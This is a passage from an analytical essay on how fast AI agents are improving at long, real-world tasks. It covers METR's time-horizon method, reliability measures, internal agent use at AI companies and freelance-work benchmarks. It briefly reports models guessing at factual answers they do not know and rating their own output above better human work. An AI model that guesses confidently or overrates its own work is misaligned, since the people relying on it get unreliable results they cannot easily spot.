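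The lag Patel expects is not especially long. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing people for invoices. He gave the same odds for human-like learning on the job by 2032. Mowshowitz would have bet on an earlier date for both, and Kokotajlo gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028. Two Anthropic researchers had told Patel they expected agents to be able to handle such a tax return by the end of 2026.

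### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025, Karpathy said he expected agents to need about a decade because they couldn't learn on the job, lacked intelligence, couldn't use a computer well and were poor at handling anything besides text. He thought the way models learn needed perhaps three to five more major advances, including a way for a model to review its work and learn from the review.

Karpathy explained that the obvious approach, training models on reflections they write about what they have done, goes wrong because those reflections are much less varied than they look. Any one seems fine, but ten reflections on the same chapter are nearly identical, just as ChatGPT seemed to have only about three jokes. A model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse.

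He explained that he had watched people make predictions about AI for about 15 years, that the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and that a decade felt right. His ten-year estimate is an experienced person's intuition, not a calculation. In response to Patel's essay, Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, rightly pointed out that a limitation on such a list can hold until somebody discovers a trick that removes it. This happened when companies began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

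In 2025, Karpathy said of agents in general that "they just don't work". That is out of date for programming and mathematics. His other standard, an agent that someone could hire like an intern and teach over time, has held up better, and only one year of his ten-year timeline has passed.

### Checkable work as the real divide

All three arguments treat acting as harder than answering. The rival explanation is that models are good at tasks that are easy to check and bad at the rest, whether the task is an answer or an action. Easy checks supply the score during training and let people discard failures afterwards, and programming benefits from both.

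Mathematics provides a good test because Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a relevant forecast beforehand. In July 2025 he listed long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data as obstacles to AI doing high-quality research on its own (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought the same obstacles kept AI from doing many other jobs, though he allowed that AI might overcome some of them soon.

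AI models improved quickly at mathematics during 2026. In February, OpenAI (2026) shared a model's attempts at ten research problems and judged that at least five were probably correct. People had guided the model, and OpenAI at first believed a sixth proof that turned out to be wrong. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that by August a newer model had produced results on ten open problems for about $2,000 worth of tokens. The model also wrote each argument in Lean, although people still helped to prepare the papers.

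Then, on October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. On average, a result took about three hours of ordinary computing. One of the most striking results, a 199-page proof about the function that governs how prime numbers are spaced, needed more than the standard procedure.

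A machine had done months' worth of human work in an afternoon without help, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail because tasks are long. However, the system's usefulness still depended heavily on checking. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it made publishable progress on about 9% of them. That is a remarkable rate for open problems, but it would be unacceptable for preparing tax returns. Mathematicians can use such a system because a failed proof does no damage and someone can identify the good ones. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

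The results are also relevant to Erdil's claim that AI's speed advantage shrinks in agentic work. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, every published result took about 32 hours of computing time, which is about 5 times faster than a month of full-time human work and 60 times faster than a year of it. Erdil's figure of less than 10 for agentic work looks too low for mathematics, though not absurdly so.

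A proof is still an answer, so the papers alone can't show whether the divide is between answering and acting or between work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check. Coding agents take actions that are easy to check, and they do well. In June 2025, Patel rated models five out of ten at tidying transcripts, choosing clips that would interest his audience and helping with essays. An oracle-like system should have excelled at these short tasks made entirely of language, but they had no right answer to check against. Both observations favour checkability as the explanation, although Patel's is one person's rating of models that are now old.

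Vending-Bench 2 is evidence against the checkability explanation. A program calculates the final bank balance, so the result is easy to check, yet the best model in September earned about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy would earn. Defenders of the explanation can reply that the check comes very late, after thousands of messages, and that companies may not have trained their models to run vending machines. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on two other explanations, that the score takes a long time to arrive and that what reinforcement learning teaches is narrow.

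How easily a task can be checked may, over time, explain less about whether agents can do it. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes how three OpenAI researchers prepared a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad using general methods intended for tasks that are hard to verify. This change would happen if such methods extend to work like business plans and customer emails.

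The explanations overlap, but they differ about where dependable agents should appear.

| Explanation | Where dependable agents should come first | Where they should come last | Awkward evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text leaves out the work behind its conclusions | Programming, with its public record of mistakes | Office work that nobody records | Success in mathematics, which rarely publishes dead ends |
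| Long tasks give few scores | Short tasks, and long ones with many scored parts | Projects judged once, after months | Rapid growth in time horizons since 2024 |
| Evolution refined everyday skills (Erdil) | Skills in which people differ enormously | Improvising, handling objects, common sense | Early mastery of language |
| Models can't learn on the job (Patel) | Work that is the same for every customer | Work that depends on one firm's habits | Blunders that need no experience to avoid |
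| Several abilities are missing (Karpathy) | Familiar kinds of code | The job of an ordinary employee, around 2035 | The speed of progress in mathematics |
| Only checkable work gives good feedback | Anything a program can score, including actions | Matters of taste and strategy, including advice | Modest earnings on Vending-Bench 2 |

An experiment could help distinguish between some of these explanations. A company could train a model on thousands of simulated shops, each with a program to count the money, and then put it in charge of a real one. If scores in the simulation stayed far below the human level despite the training, Erdil's case would look much stronger. If scores rose but the model still made mistakes in the real shop, such as ordering eggs for a kitchen without a stove, the more likely cause would be the narrowness that Ord describes. If the real shop ran well from the first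 week, without the model learning anything new on the job, that would be evidence against Patel's explanation.

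## What tests show about task length and consistency

Until somebody runs an experiment like that, most evidence on how long a task AI can finish comes from METR's time-horizon chart. Optimists and sceptics both rely on it, so it helps to know how METR makes the chart and where it might mislead.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that a program can score. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a professional a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a simulation of molecules. An eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

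METR first timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which gives a very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. If one programmer takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

METR then connected each AI model to a scaffold, had it try every task about eight times, and recorded how often it succeeded. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

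*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^*β*.

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and the researchers fit *h* and *β* to the results. The left side is the odds of success. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even, so *h* is the 50% horizon. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). In the 2025 results, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which puts *β* between about 0.8 and 1.

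To estimate the uncertainty, Kwa and colleagues redrew the tasks and runs at random 10,000 times and recalculated the horizons each time. Tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty, so a set that happened to contain harder ones would lower every model's horizon. The growth rate is therefore more certain than any one model's horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. A two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. The parts of a task must also depend on one another. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. By that rule, the landscaping firm's tax return is a long task because some decisions, such as how to treat the van, affect many others, not because it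 includes two hundred separate expenses.

### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached nearly two hours. Over that period the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the ratio between the two horizons hardly changed.

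Growth then sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Some forecasts had still predicted faster growth. When tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's horizons in *tdko's Shortform* that August, a commenter pointed out that AI 2027's curve required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The commenter doubted that any model would reach four hours in time, and none did. The best model METR had measured by mid-January, Claude Opus 4.5, completed five-hour tasks only half the time.

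The next prominent forecast was too low. On January 14, 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than double that of Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure a horizon that long.

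The length of task that AI models could complete had already become difficult to measure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and experts had guessed the length of many of them. In January METR had moved to a larger set of tasks, and METR (2026) found that the new estimates for 14 older models generally fell within their earlier confidence intervals. But by May METR was warning on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

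METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now have a 50% horizon of about one human work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. With a few weeks of the year left, Cotra's first guess has turned out too low, and the second is probably too high.

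| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | | Nguyen and Fithian |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 40 hours | | Faisal |

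A 40-hour horizon is just over four doublings beyond GPT-5's. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, models would have reached it around the start of 2028.

### How far to trust the chart

The horizons depend on how long people take to complete the tasks, and those times are often unreliable. In the 2025 study, people made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in about half of them. METR timed only the successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the larger set had no valid human time, so METR used an expert's estimate.

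ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the chart with these uncertainties included. The confidence intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. It could still be distorted because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress, so errors of that size hardly matter to a forecast several years ahead.

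Another critique, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that the exponential trend is close to a tautology. Once METR assumes a curve of this shape, a new model that solves one more task will almost certainly continue the trend. The critic could work out horizons from the models' overall accuracy, without looking at which tasks they had solved. The critic is right that the horizon is largely accuracy in more intuitive units. But accuracy could have stalled at any time since 2019, and instead it kept rising. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other parts of the method, note that METR doesn't use release dates to fit the curves, and they accept that the growth is real.

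The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. METR (2026) acknowledges that they are all self-contained and that none involves talking with a person partway through. METR therefore cannot say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace somebody who gets regular feedback from a manager or somebody who works alone.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this tidiness matters. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether anything changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

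Familiarity with a project makes a large difference too. METR had outside contractors fix a few problems in its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. On that evidence, an agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an insider two to eight hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap between 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks and those in companies' internal records, 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

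These objections give little reason to doubt that agents are improving fast at the kind of task METR uses. But a 40-hour horizon is not a good reason to expect an agent to do a week of an experienced employee's work.

### Judging quality and working out new games

METR included some tests of judgement in the November update because so much of its evidence came from work that a program can score. In one test, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a collection of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

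Newsroom America also reports that models such as Opus 5.5 have made some progress on designing tests, moving from what METR calls "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. That is hard to reconcile with the verdict that no design was useful, unless a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth running. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

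METR saw similar weaknesses when it tested individual models. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave priority to the wrong information. METR thought it probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In its evaluation of a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) saw a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but still thought the model unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. (Anthropic had the chance to review and edit that summary before METR signed it off.)

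These results only partly support the sequencing claim. Designing a useful test requires knowing what somebody wants and recognising when the result is good, skills that agents lacked in the business trials. But rating a philosophical argument is answering a question, with no need to use tools or act in the world. If models trail people at that too, the divide seems to depend more on how easily the work can be checked than on whether it involves acting.

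Models have improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a test of agentic ability. It consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

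That run used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Astra therefore gained 30 points from better surrounding software alone, which is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the sequencing claim. Even on the standard set-up, models' scores rose from almost zero to more than 70% in eight months.

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the evidence Erdil hoped to see before shortening his forecast. It also weakens the idea that exploring and adapting are skills only evolution could refine. Still, every game has one correct goal, the program shows whether the player has reached it, and wrong moves don't upset anyone. An agent trying to work out what "like last year" means has none of these advantages.

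### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model that solves a task once may fail the next time, so researchers use two measures of repeated attempts. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* is *p*^*k*. Researchers average these values over the tasks in a benchmark. Pass@*k* is the relevant measure for someone who can recognise a good result and discard the rest, such as a mathematician with a proof checker. Pass^*k* is the relevant measure for the landscaping firm if it wants to hand over its tax return every year without checking it.

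Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on both. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares GPT-5, assuming it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, with an imaginary agent that has an even chance of success on every task.

| | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
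|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's pattern | 50% | 66% | 34% |
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |

GPT-5's pattern is much easier for a firm to work with. The firm can identify the third of tasks that GPT-5 always completes and delegate those, although retrying the other tasks helps less. The pattern also fits the suggestion that a model's average obscures a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

On longer tasks, there is a large gap between what a model can sometimes do and what it does reliably. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably. Even occasional success is a sign of ability, but an employer would mostly care about how many tasks the model solves reliably.

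Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest study of consistency. They used 165 general-assistant tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service cases, such as changing a booking. The airline set originally had 50 cases, but they dropped 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers then reworded the requests, renamed parts of the tools and made a fifth of tool calls fail. Where they could, they switched off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words, so much of the remaining inconsistency came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware.

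The 15 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo (2024) to GPT-5.5 (2026). Overall reliability rose moderately in the airline cases and barely on the assistant tasks. Models usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. They coped well when a tool broke, but many did worse when the user phrased the same request differently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger ones can find more ways to do a task.

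When recent models gave 80% confidence, they tended to be right closer to 80% of the time than earlier models. But on the assistant tasks they got no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest got worse. Accurate confidence doesn't always help identify failures. If an agent completes 80% of tax returns correctly and assigns 80% confidence to each one, its confidence is accurate, but those scores don't help its owner decide which returns to check.

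The study's overall score counts consistent failure as reliable. If an agent improves from one success in ten on every task to nine in ten, its score for consistent outcomes stays at 0.64, but its chance of five successes in a row rises from one in 100,000 to 59%. So agents may have become more useful for unattended work even if their reliability score stayed flat. A flat score does show that they remained unpredictable in ways that greater ability had not removed.

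Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each. They also didn't test any models from the second half of 2026, when GPT-6 and its successors came out, so the slow trend may not have continued.

### How consistent plain answers are

If acting is the hard part, models should be more dependable when they only answer questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested how consistently models answer questions that people find easy. They collected 544 of these, starting from ones that at least one model had got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question, those five averaged 86%.

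A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get five in a row right 86% of the time, so small error rates can add up over repeated answers, as they do over a series of actions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. This could cause problems for people who photograph crumpled receipts, but models are presumably more consistent on written questions about tax law.

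Knowing when not to answer is a separate problem. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience and calculates how often a model guesses when it can't give the correct answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59% of those cases. In October the firm had measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that refused every question would score 0%, so these rates don't measure knowledge. The large differences between leading models suggest that guessing depends heavily on how a company trains its model.

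Wrong guesses do more damage when nobody sees them. A person who asks about the £600 phone may notice a strange answer or check it. If an agent guesses at the same rule while filling in the return, the guess affects the total, and the agent may apply it to forty other purchases.

AI models seem to answer questions more consistently than they carry out tasks, but the evidence is limited because the tests of answers and of agents used different models, subjects and definitions of consistency. Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison, which would run the same model many times both on questions about one field, such as bookkeeping, and on the work itself.

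### How long the lag would last

The horizon figures give a rough estimate of how long agents take to go from sometimes succeeding at a kind of task to nearly always succeeding. If the 50% horizon is *R* times the horizon at the required reliability, and horizons double every *d* months, the wait is *d* × log₂(*R*) months.

The 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon if the hazard rate is constant, and about 1,160 times as long if the rate falls during a task as Ord estimated. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take 22 months to reach the current 50% horizon in the first case and 37 months in the second. METR's own curve gives a ratio between these two, about 200, if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it roughly was in 2025.

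| Months from 50% success to | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| METR's curve | 8 | 13 | 28 |
| Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) | 10 | 16 | 37 |

We can use these waits to estimate when agents could dependably do a day's work, which was the test for the middle version of the claim. The best 50% horizon passed eight hours around the beginning of 2026. Agents would then complete eight-hour tasks 99% of the time by about the end of 2027 if the hazard is constant, and by early 2029 if it falls. Models had matched people with doctorates on science questions in late 2024, so the lag between expert answers and a dependable day's work would be between three years and a little over four, long enough to affect whom firms hire.

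The estimate assumes that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. If the pace fell back to seven months per doubling, the wait for 99% would be between 43 and 71 months.

It also assumes that the curve keeps its shape as models improve and holds far outside the tested range. The similar doubling times for 50% and 80% horizons give some support to the first assumption. The second is harder to check because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks and could be ruined by a few broken ones. METR expects these horizons to follow a similar trend, but they might not. If some failures, such as misread instructions, stay at 2% or 3% however strong the model becomes, agents would approach 99% but never reach it.

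METR's tasks also differ from ordinary jobs. If unfamiliarity with a firm sets an agent back by a factor of 5 to 18, as it did the contractors, the delay grows by 8 to 15 months. It would be longer still if horizons also grow more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, as Naam thinks they do.

The calculation assumes that nobody checks the results, so checking could shorten the wait considerably. On METR's curve, a model with a 40-hour horizon completes eight-hour tasks about four times in five. For 99% of accepted results to be correct, a firm using that model would have to catch 24 of every 25 bad ones. A good set of software tests might manage that today, but a busy landscaper skimming a tax return probably would not.

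## How agents perform on real work

A firm wondering whether agents could do its work can learn more from firms that already use them than from a benchmark. The companies that build AI have begun to publish records of their own use of agents, partly to inform public debate about AI that helps to build better AI. These records probably overstate how well agents would perform at other firms, because the AI companies' staff have the newest models, know how to use them, and spend much of their time on code, which agents are unusually good at.

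### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research "under human direction", including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Its next goal, set for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

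Working "under human direction" still takes a lot of human work. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, in which a person corrects or redirects the agent. Interns normally need this too, but it means a person has to be available while the agent works.

In November OpenAI published figures on how often agents complete tasks without any intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

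These are estimates, because researchers don't normally time their requests or mark the results. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent review each session's records and classify the outcome, and tasks were sorted by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. The report left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which, as The Rundown AI noted, limits what the success rates can show. If 30 of 100 sessions were unclear and 32 of the other 70 succeeded, the reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures aren't directly comparable.

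A more serious difficulty is that researchers also learned what to ask for. OpenAI warned that the researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October. Such a change would matter a great deal because success rates vary widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

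If agents did only these two kinds of work and never got better at either, their overall success rate would still rise from 30% to 47% if monitoring grew from a tenth to four tenths of what researchers delegate. This is a realistic worry, since the September report lists monitoring among the uses that had grown notably.

The success rate could also understate how much agents improved, because people tend to give harder jobs to an agent they have come to trust. OpenAI could find out which effect is larger by giving October's agents the tasks that researchers delegated in March, but it doesn't seem to have published such a test. Models improved quickly on fixed benchmarks over the same months, so at least some of the increase is probably real.

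The researchers behave as if agents are useful. By October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But in interviews researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the study sampled, though they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate important insights for that model's successor.

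Some of the benefit is also oracle-like. Technical help was another fast-growing use. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what agents wrote. OpenAI's researchers mostly used agents for advice and for tasks that somebody had already chosen.

### Three companies, three measures

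In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant acceleration in the company's AI research and development as a whole, and said people remained involved even where agents had automated parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

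Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The estimate weights each task by how long it would take a person, and it relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

It is tempting to rank the companies by these numbers, but they measure different things.

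| Company | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tasks that agents finish without intervention | Delegated tasks of two to four hours | 46% (October) |
| Google | Changes that a person steered or contributed to | Code changes | 88% (October) |
| Anthropic | Work that Claude leads under supervision | AI research and development, weighted by human time | 26% (August) |

A single laboratory could report all three results. Suppose its researchers delegate 100 four-hour tasks to agents and do another 920 hours of work themselves. The agents finish 46 tasks alone, finish 40 with some help, and fail at 14, so their success rate is 46% by OpenAI's measure. If they do most of the work on all 86 finished tasks, they lead 344 of the 1,320 hours, or 26% by Anthropic's measure. Suppose also that each finished task produces one code change and the researchers make 300 more in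 their own work. Of the 386 changes, 46 involve no steering, so 88% need a person by Google's measure.

The real companies presumably differ, but these figures can't show by how much, or how much faster research is going. To gauge the speed of research, METR looked at Anthropic's benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks and found them improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought help from AI explained most of the speed-up, but it did not run an experiment to confirm this. Outsiders can't check the reasoning fully either, because Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

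Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warns against reading Anthropic's chart as showing fully automated research. He argues that delegating a task is different from automating it, and that automating every task is still different from automating the process that connects them. The chart also has a higher level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, and that level is still at zero. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to write down but necessary. He points to software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers.

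In an example from Anthropic, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the new version. The engineer's decision may take a minute, but deployment is the hardest step to undo, and the work before it is only a draft.

### Freelancers and other professionals

The best evidence from outside the laboratories comes from tests built from real jobs. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product designs, animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. Half had taken more than about 11 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

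In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. The failures were often basic, such as corrupted files, videos that stopped too early, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

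This is one of the strongest pieces of evidence against the strong version of the sequencing claim. The projects are long and varied, and many produce work that a program can't easily score, such as an animation. Yet models improved about 16-fold in little more than a year without any acknowledged breakthrough in continual learning. The results are easier to reconcile with the middle version, since a client who hired the best of these agents would still be disappointed with nearly three in five projects.

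Models did much better on OpenAI's benchmark GDPval at the start of that period. Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, to turn their own work into tasks. Each task supplies a detailed request and any files it needs, and asks for a finished product such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the model's product with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. In September 2025, these graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the expert's or better in just under 48% of comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

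Within a few weeks in autumn 2025, GDPval suggested that AI was close to matching professionals, while the *Remote Labor Index* suggested that it could do hardly any of a freelancer's work. GDPval defines its tasks carefully, but the *Remote Labor Index* also supplies a brief and files, so much of the difference must come from the work itself. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, which are close to what language models were trained on, while freelance projects often need video, sound or three-dimensional models.

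Hong tried six models on Epoch AI's own work in November 2026, and none met the group's standard for employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. But two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The models could average 82% without a single pass because work can be mostly good and still not be fit to use. A tax return that handles 82% of a firm's expenses correctly, for example, is not 82% as useful as a correct one. The models fell short mainly in judgement. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that asking them to check it again would have helped less than one might hope. Epoch is a small organisation with demanding standards, so other employers might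 have accepted more of the work.

### How much of the problem is the brief

Everyday work rarely comes with a brief as good as GDPval's. If the landscaping firm's tax return were a GDPval task, the brief would state that the firm bought the van in the spring and can't use last year's mileage rate, that the £480 payment to the garden centre was a birthday present, and which suppliers have the fourteen missing receipts. Whoever wrote that brief would already have done much of the difficult work. The remaining work is long, but it is close to a series of questions with known answers.

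Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting the requests to less than half their original length, so that GPT-5 had to work out more of the context itself, including what to work on and where to find what it needed. The model did worse. This is probably the cleanest evidence that having to define the task accounts for part of the gap, since the model and the underlying work stayed the same. But the test covered only one model, from 2025, and later models may be better at filling in what a request leaves out.

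OpenAI's records give a rough idea of the size of the effect. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention, and those tasks would otherwise have failed, then human guidance more than doubled the number of long tasks that agents completed. This is an upper limit on the value of a better brief, because some interventions were probably unnecessary and others corrected mistakes that no brief would have prevented, such as a bug in the code.

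In the *Remote Labor Index*, agents get the same brief that a human freelancer had, and the best of them still produces unacceptable work on 59% of projects. Defining the task therefore can't be the whole problem, or even most of it for work of this kind. Recognising a poor result seems to matter about as much, because a freelancer who noticed that a house had changed shape between two drawings would fix the drawings before sending them.

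A clear brief should close more of the gap for documents and code than for animation, because models already produce good documents and code when given good instructions. This fits the very uneven results at OpenAI. A request to watch a training run and report problems defines nearly the whole task in one sentence. Code that serves a model to millions of users has to meet many requirements that engineers know but haven't written down, though it may also just be harder to write.

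### Are workplace horizons tens of times shorter?

The writer Ramez Naam draws a much broader conclusion from the OpenAI and Google figures. He argues that forecasters have relied on benchmarks that badly overstate what agents can do at work, and that the gap is widening every month. Besides the 33-fold gap at OpenAI and the 41-fold gap at Google, both for 80% horizons, he calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overshoots by more than 110 times in both cases.

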